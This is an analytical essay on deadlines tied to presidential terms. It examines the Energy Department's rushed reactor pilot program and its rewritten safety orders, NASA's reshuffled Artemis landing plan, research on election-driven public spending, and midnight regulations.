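The companies had wanted this for years. "The NRC is not built for R&D," said Isaiah Taylor, the founder of the startup Valar Atomics, in NPR's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*. The department's new Reactor Pilot Program offered faster approval but no money, and in August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies. Three were from Oklo, whose board Wright had sat on until he became secretary. One of the three was a test version of a design that the NRC had rejected in 2022 because of gaps in Oklo's accident analysis. Oklo replied that it had won its places in an open competition and had continued its safety work since the rejection.

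The order also gave each applicant a team to help speed its application. The team's members reported directly to the secretary and were to include people from any office with the power to approve or oppose the project. The department told NPR that these "concierge teams" had no authority over its safety reviewers. That may be formally true, but the reviewers knew what their superiors wanted. In June 2025 Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company executives that the safety officials would do "whatever we need to ensure that the government is not stopping you".

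About 30 department experts and around a dozen more on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs. The Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the final check that a separate team made before each startup. The team read documents, interviewed site staff and watched them demonstrate their procedures. It listed problems to fix before or after startup and sent a recommendation to the official who made the go/no-go decision. Some of the team came from offices that clean up old nuclear sites, which gave them a little distance from the program. But they still worked for Wright, who had publicly promised in February that several reactors would be critical before July 4.

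### The rewritten safety orders

The Energy Department regulates its reactors partly through internal directives called orders. It can change an order without the public comment period that a federal regulation would require. In the fall and winter of 2025, officials rewrote the orders for the pilot program and gave the new versions to the companies, but not to the public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of them in January 2026 and compared them with the old ones. Officials had cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length.

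| Subject | Old orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, more than 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radiation doses | Keep them as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer responsible for each | Requirement removed |
| Water supplies | Protect them with the best available technology | Requirement removed |
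| Radioactive waste in public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |

Officials cut security requirements, including detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and how many hours a guard could work. They also raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to open an accident investigation.

A page count is a crude measure of safety, since old rulebooks contain repetition. Some of the changes also have credible support. Huff agreed with many people in the industry that operators had taken the rule on low doses too far and that it was worth reconsidering. Removing the designated engineers is harder to justify. The department called them an "unnecessary burden" and said it had other ways to ensure safety, but an engineer in that job is most likely to know that a system is not ready and most entitled to say so.

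The department said that cutting unnecessary rules would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety", and that it had shared early copies with companies while it was still developing the rules. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and were not drafts. A month after NPR's report, the department responded to a freedom of information request by telling the broadcaster that the orders were now on a public website, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

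The department's case is weakest on secrecy, because posting a finished document takes hardly any time. Publishing the rules might have brought objections, but it would also have let outsiders check the reactors against them, as they could check vaccines against the FDA's two-month rule. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chair whom Trump had fired, doubted that the cuts would save much time. The detailed rules had at least told companies how to comply.

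Environmental reviews became shorter too. On April 22, 2026, the Department of Energy's *CX-271015* (2026) placed Valar's reactor in a category of projects that need no detailed environmental study. The department approved the reactor's final safety analysis the next day, according to slides by the NRC, and the reactor started up eight weeks later. It was in Utah, where fallout from nuclear bomb tests in Nevada had once drifted over towns. During a department discussion of radiation exposure, a staffer joked that Utah had "been downwind before", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In pushing Trump nuclear plan, DOGE cracked jokes about risks to Utah* (2026). The joke doesn't prove that the review was careless.

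### Four reactors in a month

| Company and reactor | Critical in 2026 | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | June 18 | A state-run energy laboratory in Utah |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo Atomics, test version of the Aalo-X | July 4, 12:20 a.m. | Idaho National Laboratory |

On July 1 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had fulfilled the president's directive. Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) saw a "confusing asterisk", because Deployable was in Launch Pad, a second program for companies outside the original ten, rather than the Reactor Pilot Program. The department had announced the first four Launch Pad companies only at the end of April. Aalo was in the pilot program, so its startup removed the objection less than 24 hours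 before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026).

On a strict reading, the order still had not been carried out, because Trump had asked for a pilot program outside the national laboratories and only Valar's reactor was outside one. A company at a national laboratory can use its experienced staff and existing facilities, so three startups in Idaho are weaker evidence that companies can do this elsewhere.

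### What zero-power criticality shows

The milestone that all four companies reached was zero-power criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction that produces almost no heat and no electricity. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the core, the surrounding material absorbs others, and some split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new splits that each split causes. If 1,000 atoms split in the first generation, then 1,000 × kⁿ split n generations later. After 100 generations:

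- With k = 0.99, the number has fallen to 366 and the reaction is dying out.
- With k = 1, it is still 1,000.
- With k = 1.01, it has grown to about 2,700.

A reactor is critical when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before, so that the ratio between them, k, equals 1. This ratio doesn't depend on power, so the reaction can sustain itself at less than a watt or at a billion watts. Even Jake Kincer and Natalie Houghtalen, who work for ClearPath, a conservative clean-energy group that supports the program, describe criticality as an early milestone and point out that scientists first achieved it in 1942 with a pile of bricks (Kincer and Houghtalen, 2026).

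The test shows that the fuel and other core materials behave as the designers calculated, and that operators can hold the reaction steady. It also shows that a company can obtain nuclear fuel, build a core, train a crew and write a safety analysis that the department accepts. Several of these companies were only a few years old and had never operated a reactor.

A power reactor must also carry heat out of the core for years, at temperatures that make its parts expand and so change k, while radiation slowly damages its materials. Its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and failure to remove that heat melted the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A core that has run only at zero power contains very little radioactive waste and produces almost no heat after shutdown. The low power kept the startups safe, but it also meant they provided little evidence about the accidents people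 fear most.

The Department of Energy overstated the result of Antares's test when it wrote that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, was more careful, telling the Washington Examiner that the reactor had not generated electricity or run at full power, and that every later step depended on the test's result.

Some of the hardware also differed from what the companies plan to sell. Antares set up the Mark-0 to run at zero power, unlike the R1 reactor it intends to sell, according to Nuclear News' *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026). Deployable plans to sell a reactor cooled by hot helium gas, but the NRC's slides describe the Idaho version as a low-power assembly that used water to slow its neutrons. Aalo's core was full-scale, but the company will need a second reactor to make electricity.

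Valar went further than the others. It had checked the physics of its design in November 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a zero-power test core in Nevada, according to Valar Atomics' *Carbon & Emery County, Utah*. At a public event on July 1, 2026, staff plugged a desktop computer into the Ward 250 reactor and raised the reactor to 37% of full power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage*.

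Deseret News (2026) reported an output of 100 kilowatts of electricity. The NRC's slides list 100 kilowatts of heat, reached on July 2, which is much more plausible. The Energy Department had rated the reactor at 250 kilowatts of heat, and 37% of that is about 93 kilowatts. A reactor turns only part of its heat into electricity.

### A milestone that companies could reach

The order set a milestone that a small company could reach in about a year. If Trump had asked for three reactors supplying the grid by July 4, he would almost certainly not have got them. He asked only for criticality and set no power level, so companies could meet the goal with simplified reactors. This was not a scope cut like Golden Dome's, because nobody had officially promised more.

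The department could also meet its goal with any three of the 11 pilot projects. Suppose that each project had a 30% chance of meeting the date, and that the chances were independent. The chance of at least three successes would have been 2.7% (0.3³) with only three projects, but 69% with 11. The real chances were not independent, because one department reviewed every design and a delay there could have held up all of them. Three of the 11 projects met the date, which is close to the assumed 30%.

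Having more reactors than the goal required probably made the program safer. Apollo 8 and HealthCare.gov had no substitutes, so a delay to either would have endangered the whole goal. An Energy Department reviewer could hold back one reactor and still have ten others that might meet the deadline, at least until the last few weeks. The companies had more reason to hurry, because each wanted to impress investors and customers with its own reactor.

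### What the date achieved, and what it risked

Supporters can point to the long gap between new reactor types before the order. The Mark-0 was the first new type of reactor to go critical at Idaho National Laboratory in more than 50 years, according to Nuclear News' *INL hosts talk of nuclear successes, next criticalities* (2026). Breakthrough Journal argues that the American industry had got out of the habit of building prototypes and went straight from paper designs to full commercial plants, so it found its mistakes when they were most expensive to fix. On this view, the data and experience from the test reactors matter more than the date.

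The timing suggests that the date had an effect, since four companies finished within 31 days of one another, the last on the anniversary itself. But the order that set the date also replaced the regulator, and the companies were raising a lot of private money. Antares alone had raised more than $140 million. No similar group of companies got the new approval process without the deadline, so nobody can say how much the process and the deadline each contributed. The new process was probably necessary to start the reactors by July, and the date gave officials and companies a reason to use it quickly.

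Critics objected months before the startups. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told NPR that "this is how to have an accident". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to setting any timeline for judging whether a new design is safe. Four successful startups do not prove the critics wrong, because four, like Apollo's few flights, are too few to rule out a high risk. If each startup had carried a 10% chance of a serious accident, there would still have been a 66% chance that all four went well. The true risk was probably far lower, since the cores were small and three of them barely produced any heat. Nick Touran, an independent nuclear consultant, noted that a smaller reactor also has a less severe worst case.

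The more serious worry is that the NRC may reuse the Energy Department's safety reviews when it licenses commercial reactors. The NRC has agreed to create a faster route to a commercial license for designs that the department has authorized and tested. It told NPR that if the department's safety analysis is sound, it will "build on that work, not repeat it". Macfarlane wants the NRC to do its own analysis. She has a good argument, because an error that is harmless in a core at zero power could be dangerous in a commercial reactor, and companies hope to build hundreds of them. The faster route is reasonable for the core physics, which the startups did test. The tests provide much less reason to skip a new review of cooling or of accidents at full power.

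### Toward power since July

A fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality about a month after the anniversary. It was the first in the program on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*). Antares has moved on to the Mark-1, which is meant to produce electricity. By late October the company had signed a multi-year fuel fabrication deal and advanced in the department's review (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*).

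Antares expects to generate electricity in 2027 and to put reactors on military bases in 2028. Aalo plans to power a data center in Idaho with a 10-megawatt reactor in 2027. That reactor will have to get rid of tens of megawatts of heat, hundreds of times as much as Valar's reactor produced in July.

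## Artemis and Moon landings timed to presidential terms

The reactor companies could meet their deadline with cores that produced almost no heat, but there is no similarly easy way to land on the Moon. Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon and later build a base there, has had two official landing dates that fall in the last full year of a presidential term, 2024 and 2028. NASA missed the first, and in February 2026 it rearranged its missions to keep the second.

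### A crew on the first flight?

In early 2017 NASA was building the Space Launch System (SLS), a giant rocket, and Orion, a capsule for astronauts. It planned to launch them together for the first time in late 2018, without a crew. That February the agency's acting head, Robert Lightfoot, ordered a study of adding a crew to that flight. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, said the request came from the new Trump White House but that NASA's own ideas might have inspired it, according to The Space Review's *The risks and benefits of accelerating crewed SLS missions*.

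A crew would have needed a life-support system, which NASA had not planned to finish until the second flight. To install it, technicians would have had to remove other equipment from the capsule. The rocket's upper stage was not approved for carrying people, and Congress had told NASA to stop working on that approval. A crewed flight would also have tested Orion less, lasting eight or nine days instead of the planned three weeks or more, during which the capsule was due to be taken to its limits. The chair of NASA's safety panel, Patricia Sanders, asked for "a compelling rationale" before anyone accepted the extra risk.

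Early in the study, Gerstenmaier said that NASA might as well keep its existing plan if the crewed flight could not launch by the end of 2019. In May NASA reported that adding a crew was technically feasible but would cost another $600–900 million and push the launch into 2020. NASA and the White House then decided together to fly without a crew, according to *First SLS/Orion Launch Slips to 2019, No Crew*. NASA later acknowledged, in a summary quoted by Inverse, that a crewed flight would have required "an increased risk acceptance".

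A launch in early 2020 would still have come before that year's election, so the White House gave up a possible campaign success. The flight was easy to drop because nobody had publicly promised it. Gerstenmaier's limit probably helped too, because he had stated it before he knew what the study would find.

The decision looks good in hindsight. The rocket did not fly until November 2022, on the mission now called Artemis I, and Orion's heat shield eroded unexpectedly on the return to Earth. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) describes how the investigation significantly delayed the next mission. The capsule came down safely, so a crew might have too, but NASA would have discovered the problem with people on board.

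### The order to land by 2024

On March 26, 2019, Vice President Mike Pence announced that American astronauts would land at the Moon's south pole in 2024, which would have been the last full year of a second Trump term. Few people thought this achievable, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026).

NASA planned only three launches. Artemis I would fly without a crew, Artemis II would take a crew around the Moon, and Artemis III would land. Orion could not land on the Moon, so NASA decided to get a lander, along with new spacesuits, through partnerships with companies. In 2021 it hired SpaceX to build the lander, a version of its Starship rocket. That left about three years to develop a vehicle that needed refueling in space, which nobody had done with the very cold propellants Starship uses. Two years later NASA gave a second lander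 contract to Blue Origin.

The landing date slipped to 2025, then 2026, then mid-2027, according to IFLScience, and in mid-2025 it slipped again to early 2028. But the three-launch sequence stayed the same, and despite gaining more than three years, NASA still had no crewed test of the lander before the landing itself. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle program manager who chaired NASA's outside advisers on human exploration until 2024, said this had always been troubling. The target date was probably not the only reason there was no such test. NASA was launching the SLS about once every three years, so an extra test would have used up a scarce rocket.

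### The panel's warning

On February 25, 2026, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, published its annual report. It rated the planned Artemis III landing as high risk. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* describes its main objection, the "stacking of firsts" in a single mission. The crew would depend on:

- the first lander to refuel in orbit
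- the first docking between Orion and that lander, in orbit around the Moon
- the first use of new spacesuits
- the first landing at the lunar south pole
- the first takeoff from the Moon since 1972, in a vehicle that had never carried people.

If each of these five steps independently had a 95% chance of going well, all five would go well 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Not every failure would be fatal, since a refueling problem would only keep the lander from leaving Earth orbit. Mueller's all-up tests for Apollo also combined many firsts, but they carried no crew.

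The panel had doubts about the lander, Starship, which by early 2026 had made 11 test flights with mixed results and had not reached Earth orbit. The panel thought getting it ready to land people within the next few years was "probably not achievable". It also questioned whether a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide should land on rough, badly lit ground. It was more confident about Artemis II.

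### A new sequence for the same date

Two days later Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, announced a different sequence of missions.

| Mission | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis III | First landing, 2028 | Docking test in Earth orbit, mid-2027 |
| Artemis IV | First flight of a more powerful SLS | First landing, early 2028 |
| Artemis V | Landing in 2030 | Second landing, late 2028 |

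In the new Artemis III, a crew in Orion will dock with one or both landers close to Earth. Isaacman compared the old plan to going straight from Apollo 8 to a landing, which he called "not a pathway to success" (collectSPACE, 2026). Hale likened the new mission to Apollo 9, which tested the lunar module in Earth orbit.

The panel's report is unlikely to have caused NASA's change of plan two days later. Isaacman said that NASA had reached its conclusions independently and had been discussing the plan with companies for several weeks. The panel had also already made its recommendation public on December 19 and raised the same concern in its 2023 report, according to isstracker.pl's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. Officials said the idea had been around inside the agency for some time, and that a December 2025 presidential order and new money from Congress had made it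 possible. The panel may still have helped by making the old plan harder to defend, and Isaacman told its members that he agreed with every point.

The new plan follows the panel's advice about the mission, but NASA kept the landing in early 2028 despite the panel's doubts about the schedule, moving it from one flight to the next. The docking test can happen so soon because the landers can reach Orion in Earth orbit without refueling, but it will not test refueling, landing or takeoff, which are the hardest steps. NASA does want each company to land on the Moon and take off again without a crew before its lander carries people. The spacesuits will get a partial test. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that officials said in June 2026 they would fly a stand-in suit on Blue Origin's lander during Artemis III and try out the real one at the International Space Station.

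NASA also openly cut the program's scope. It gave up the more powerful version of its SLS rocket and stopped work on that version's launch tower, and in March it paused Gateway, a small station planned for lunar orbit. All three were already in trouble. Gateway's living quarters had a corrosion problem, and the tower would have been hard to have ready for a launch in 2028. These cuts freed NASA to build one standard rocket and launch it about every ten months.

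So the safeguard worked in part, and NASA also kept its date by other means. The redesign makes the first landing safer than it would have been on Artemis III. It also gives NASA a second chance to land before the president's term ends in January 2029, because the late-2028 flight could still land if the early-2028 landing slips. That only helps if NASA can launch every ten months, and its first two Artemis flights were almost three and a half years apart.

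Chandra (2026), in *Artemis Rewritten*, points out that the change also brings new risks. One is that NASA will have less than a year between the docking test and the first landing. If the test reveals a problem as serious as the heat shield damage on Artemis I, NASA will have to fly before it has a full explanation or give up the early date.

Kennedy's deadline came with a rapidly growing budget, but the Artemis deadline hasn't. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, and officials from 25 of its 36 major projects told GAO that the losses had affected their projects. The White House has twice proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than a fifth. Congress largely refused the first time and separately added $4.1 billion for the rockets that would fly Artemis IV and V.

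### The odds of 2028

NASA had hoped to launch Artemis II on March 6, 2026, but found a helium problem in the upper stage and rolled the rocket back for repairs, which delayed the launch by almost a month. Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took off on April 1, flew around the Moon and returned safely after ten days. The flight tested Orion's life support with people aboard for the first time.

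The landers are much further behind. In late April neither company had built a version that could keep astronauts alive, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (Dinner, 2026). Scientific American reported that each lander will need around a dozen tanker flights to fill up for one trip to the Moon. GAO found in July that the key demonstrations of refueling and of an uncrewed landing were more than a year late. In late May Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which is meant to launch its lander, exploded on the pad in Florida. IFLScience noted that leaked SpaceX documents from November 2025 put a landing no earlier than September 2028. If that date is right, SpaceX's lander would miss the early-2028 flight and could only make the later one.

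Officials have been fairly cautious about the odds. When a reporter asked Trump on April 29 whether astronauts would land during his term, he said, "We have a shot at it," and added that he avoided the word "definitely" because reporters would then call a miss a failure. Isaacman called the plan "achievable" and said NASA would protect two opportunities in 2028. Outside experts were more pessimistic. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, told The New York Times that he and most others would consider the date unrealistic, according to a summary by Izmailov for the Russian site Vesti.ru. A former head of NASA's commercial spaceflight division agreed with Dreier.

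The program's record also suggests a landing after 2028. In March 2019 the planned landing was at most 5¾ years away, and in February 2026 it was about 2 years away, so seven years of work had brought it 3¾ years closer. At that rate the last 2 years would take about 3.7 years (2 × 7/3.75), and astronauts would land in late 2029. This forecast is crude and may be unfair to NASA, because the 2024 date was never realistic. But counting from January 2024, when NASA was aiming for September 2026, gives an even later date.

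The docking test has also begun to fall behind schedule. In September Isaacman told employees that Artemis III was about three months late and that a launch in the summer of 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). On October 23 NASA presented a detailed plan for the flight but gave no firm launch date within 2027 (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA also said it would not choose between the two landers until tests showed which was the obvious choice (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). Waiting is sensible because a problem with one lander need not stop the program, though the two are not fully independent, since both depend on refueling in orbit.

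*Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) is the prepared text of a speech in which Isaacman rejected the belief that "more time, more money, and flying less" make NASA's work safer. He is right about flying less, since launch teams lose their skills when flights are rare. His claim about time is weaker, because engineers need time to fix the problems that tests reveal. He also noted that NASA went from Apollo 7 to the first landing in nine months, but NASA now has no stock of landers comparable to the hardware it had then. By his own account, when Apollo 7 came home, the rocket for Apollo 8 was on the launch pad, the one for Apollo 9 was in the assembly building, and the lunar module for Apollo 10 had arrived.

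### China or the calendar?

Officials also say they are hurrying to land before China, which aims to put people on the Moon by 2030. Isaacman said in October that China would soon have what it needed to do so within three years. In 2025 NASA reopened the contract for the first landing, partly because of SpaceX's slow progress and China's pace, and both SpaceX and Blue Origin offered faster plans, according to jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig*.

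Competition with China explains why NASA wants to land soon, but it doesn't explain as well why both target dates fell just before the end of a presidential term. The case for a political motive is stronger for 2024, a date few people thought realistic, than for 2028. Before Trump returned to office, GAO had suggested that the landing would probably slip to 2028. Isaacman said in February that the new plan made sense with or without a rival.

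Until late 2028, the goals of beating China and landing during the president's term call for the same schedule. A landing in the spring of 2029 would probably still beat China, but it would come after the president's term ends. If the last flight of 2028 isn't ready, NASA can wait a few months and miss only the political deadline.

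## Elections and the timing of public investment

Both of NASA's target dates for a Moon landing fell just before the end of a presidential term, but two dates are too few to show a pattern. Economists have compared public budgets in many election years with those in the years between to look for political budget cycles, which are regular shifts in the level or kind of spending as an election approaches. Most of the evidence concerns deficits, roads and other public works rather than research programs.

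### Voters with short memories

The observation is older than the theory. According to a review by Dubois, an economist named Åkerman showed in 1947 that short-term economic cycles in the United States between 1830 and 1945 followed the four-year presidential cycle, but he gave no precise mechanism. Nordhaus (1989) later summarized the mechanism that he himself had proposed in 1975:

1. A government can lower unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy.
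2. Prices then rise faster, and some of that inflation arrives only later.
3. Voters judge the government on past results, and they remember recent ones best.
4. The government therefore fights inflation early in its term, when the pain has time to fade, and stimulates the economy as the next election approaches.

If voters give each year of a four-year term half the weight of the next, a gain in the fourth year counts eight times as much as the same gain in the first. The model also predicts that inflation will be too high on average, because politicians care little about harm that comes after the vote.

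*Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (Brender and Drazen, 2005) notes that a strong economy helps incumbents win, but that researchers have found little sign, especially in developed countries, of the regular rise in economic activity before elections that the theory predicts. Another weakness of the theory is that it requires voters to be misled in the same way every four years. Economists turned to studying budgets, which governments control more directly than unemployment.

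### Spending as a signal

Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, showed that a political budget cycle can arise even if voters understand what politicians are doing. In his model, competent politicians can provide more public services from the same taxes. Politicians know how competent they are before voters do. Because competence lasts, voters want to judge it before they choose, and they do so by looking at the spending they can observe at once.

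A competent incumbent spends more on visible services before the vote, just enough that a less competent one would not find it worthwhile to match. This spending lets voters correctly identify the more competent politicians, but it also means that those politicians are the ones who distort the budget.

Drazen and Eslava (2005), in *Electoral Manipulation via Expenditure Composition*, built a related model in which voters try to judge priorities instead of competence. Some incumbents want to build what voters value, while others would rather spend the money on bureaucracy, which the model calls "desks". Either kind may build roads before an election. Let p be the share of politicians who share the voters' priorities, and q the chance that one who prefers desks will build roads anyway. When voters see new roads, the probability that the incumbent shares their priorities is p/(p + (1 − p)q).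 If p is 50%:

- With q = 0, the probability is 100%.
- With q = 0.5, it is 67%.
- With q = 1, it is still 50%, so the roads have told voters nothing.

Voters can reasonably reward an incumbent for new roads as long as some politicians would not have built them. Total spending is fixed in this model, so more money for roads means less for something else.

### Deficits in election years

Shi and Svensson (2006), in *Political budget cycles*, found that government deficits grew by almost 1% of GDP in election years, and by more in developing countries. Brender and Drazen suspected that young democracies accounted for such results. They compared election years with other years in each of 68 democracies, adjusting for income, trade, the age of the population and the state of the economy. They counted a democracy as new if its competitive elections had begun during the period they studied. De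 Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, examined 104 poorer and middle-income countries.

| Study | Countries | Years | Rise in the deficit in an election year, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Svensson | 85, democratic or not | 1975–1995 | Almost 1 |
| Brender and Drazen | All 68 democracies | 1960–2001 | 0.35 |
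| Brender and Drazen | 36 new democracies | 1960–2001 | 0.87 |
| Brender and Drazen | 32 established democracies | 1960–2001 | 0.11 (may be chance) |
| de Haan and colleagues | 104 emerging and developing economies | 1993–2022 | 0.6, leaving out interest payments |

The figure for established democracies has a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points, so a rise of up to 0.37% of GDP is still possible. Brender and Drazen attribute the gap between old and new democracies to what voters know. Where the press and public institutions report on the budget, voters can recognize an election-year deficit and punish it. Voters who are new to elections may reward the spending because they can't see how the government paid for it.

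If what matters is how well informed voters are, the age of a democracy is only a rough guide. Janku and Libich (2018) grouped the mostly rich countries of the OECD by how well informed their voters were. In the worst-informed third, the budget balance deteriorated by 1% of GDP in election years. In a middle group that included the United States, Britain, France and Germany, it deteriorated by 0.75%, but only between 1995 and 2008. In *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, Klomp and de Haan (2013) found that elections hardly affected fiscal policy in most of the 65 democracies they studied. The exceptions included both young and established democracies.

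Published averages may also exaggerate the effect. If 100 teams looked for a cycle that did not exist, about five would find a statistically significant one by chance, and journals might publish only those five. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, tested for this bias by pooling 1,037 regressions from 46 studies. They found little if any systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report such manipulation, although this bias had shrunk over 25 years.

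That verdict is not final. Cazals and Mandon (2016) had concluded, in a draft based on more regressions, that leaders do manipulate budgets, though less than scholars claimed. De Haan and his co-authors cite another 2016 meta-analysis that found small but real cycles. The average effect on national deficits is therefore probably small, and in well-informed democracies it may be zero.

The pooled results are also a poor guide to shifts within a budget. In their draft, Cazals and Mandon excluded single-country studies and measures of each category's share of spending. They included some estimates for separate categories, such as capital spending, but more than two thirds of their estimates concerned total spending, total revenue or the overall balance. If a government moved money from maintenance to new roads without changing its total spending, those estimates would not show the shift.

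### More roads, same budget

Drazen and Eslava looked for exactly this kind of shift in the accounts of nearly 1,100 Colombian municipalities from 1987 to 2000. Colombian law fixes the dates of local elections, so mayors could not call a vote when the budget happened to look good. Mayors also could not run for immediate re-election, but they could help their parties keep the office. In the period before an election:

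- Investment, which includes roads, power and water plants, rose by about 15%.
- Current transfers, mainly to retirees, temporary workers and other levels of government, fell by close to 30%.
- Interest payments fell by close to 10%.
- Total spending rose by about 3% at most.

Voters responded as the model predicts. The incumbent party's vote rose by about 1% when the share of spending that went to investment rose by 10%, and fell by about 4% with an unusually large deficit. The result on votes is less certain than the one on spending, because a capable mayor might build more roads and also be popular for other reasons.

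National governments behave somewhat differently. Veiga and Veiga (2014) used data on up to 107 countries and found that where total spending rose before elections, the increase went mostly to current spending, not to investment. In mature democracies, governments moved money between categories without changing total spending. Construction time is probably one reason for the difference from Colombia. A town can pave a road within a year, but a national government that starts a railway in an election year will not finish it by polling day, whereas it can raise wages or benefits immediately.

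### Finishing before the vote

Studies of individual projects bear more directly on launch dates. In *Elections and project delivery in public work procurement*, Chong, Klien and Moore (2014) looked for a "red ribbon effect", a tendency to finish projects before elections, in 1,634 French municipalities. Public works contracts were more likely to end in the years before the 2007 parliamentary election in towns whose mayors were running for parliament than in towns whose mayors were not. All the towns faced the same national election, so the difference suggests that the mayors' own ambitions influenced the timing.

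The economist Benjamin Marx found similar behavior in World Bank projects in Africa. Governments sped up completion as elections approached, concentrated on visible projects and finished old ones before starting new ones. Voters rewarded incumbents for completing basic infrastructure and social services, but not for projects in other sectors. Marx also found that governments had not simply shifted effort from other years. The faster completion is therefore a benefit of elections in countries that leave many projects unfinished, as Ghana does.

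Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri (2026), in *Elections and Rural Road Construction*, studied 150,000 rural roads in India over a decade and found that road-building increased before state elections. They found no loss in quality, no extra cost and no extra delay, but they did find distortions in which roads the authorities chose to build. King's College London's summary, *Is there a link between political cycles and road building*, reports that the increase came in the stages people notice most, the award of a contract and the completion of the road. The increase was also larger where fewer people could read, which fits the idea that uninformed voters judge politicians by what they can see.

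The Indian result does not hold everywhere. *Contract clientelism*, a study of infrastructure contracts in Colombia, describes how incumbents awarded low-quality contracts during campaigns in exchange for donations that helped them buy votes. Ferraresi, Rizzo and Secomandi found that Italian towns invested more in roads in the year before an election than in the election year. The difference was 26% in towns with few construction firms and 40% in towns with many. Politicians may therefore favor roads partly because building them pleases construction firms.

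Visible projects can win votes in a long-established democracy too. Research published by the Cato Institute estimates that road projects funded by the US stimulus law of 2009 raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.7 percentage points within three miles of a project's starting point. The estimate assumes that, without the projects, voting nearby would have changed as it did farther away.

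### Elections without real competition

Brender and Drazen left out countries without competitive elections, reasoning that a leader who cannot lose has no reason to spend more to win votes. But de Haan and his co-authors found that deficits rose around elections in both democracies and non-democracies. Autocrats may want to win by a large margin to discourage opponents, and they can also use the results to see where their support is weak.

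The effect probably depends on how much a ruler has to fear. In a study of 119 countries reviewed by de Haan and colleagues, Shmuel finds the largest cycles in weak autocracies and new democracies, and no significant cycle in strong autocracies or established democracies. The studies in that review concern elections, so their results may not apply to one-party states such as China, where the important dates are party congresses and officials depend on their superiors for promotion.

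In the same data, governments reversed only part of the extra spending after the vote, mainly by cutting investment, and the deficits did not shrink back. The spending that rose most clearly before elections was the government's wage bill, so cuts to long-term projects partly paid for higher government pay.

### From roads to rockets

None of these studies covers spacecraft, reactors or large software systems, so they support only a limited inference about technology programs. Officials who face an election tend to favor work that voters can see and that will be finished before the election, and they have less reason to favor maintenance, testing and other work that voters don't see. HealthCare.gov is consistent with this. The public part of the site opened on the promised day, but the automated payments to insurers were still unfinished more than two years later. However, the site opened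 in a year without a national election, so the example shows a bias toward visible work more than an effect of voting.

The finding that haste did not harm Indian roads is weak evidence that it would not harm a technology program. Engineers know roughly how long a rural road takes because they have built many, but they lack that experience with a new spacecraft. A government with thousands of roads can also pick the ones that are nearly ready, whereas NASA has only one first landing to schedule.

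The electoral reward is probably also smaller, because a Moon landing changes few people's lives, while a new road is used every day. President Trump, who wants a Moon landing and a working Golden Dome before his second term ends, cannot run again. Like the Colombian mayors, he might hope to help his party, but a wish to finish the projects under his own name explains his deadlines at least as well.

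## Rules rushed out at the end of a presidency

Before an election, officials tend to favor work that voters will see and like. Afterwards, a departing president no longer needs votes but has only about eleven weeks to finish any remaining work. Rules that federal agencies issue between the presidential election in November and the successor's inauguration on January 20 are called midnight regulations. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Midnight Regulations*, a burst of rules has accompanied every change of president since Jimmy Carter handed over to Ronald Reagan, whichever party was leaving.

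### Why rules arrive late

Rules often come late because work on them was delayed. To issue a major rule, an agency normally has to draft it, publish it for comment, answer the comments, estimate costs and benefits, and satisfy reviewers at the White House. Each delay pushes the rule closer to January 20, the last day the administration that began it can finish it. Congress and the courts also set some deadlines at the end of the year. Late rules are especially common under one-term presidents, who have had less time to carry out their plans, according to Roll Call's *Obama Inches Closer to Midnight Rules* (2012).

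A president may also want to bind their successor. A finished rule stays in force until someone undoes it, which normally takes another round of drafts and comments.

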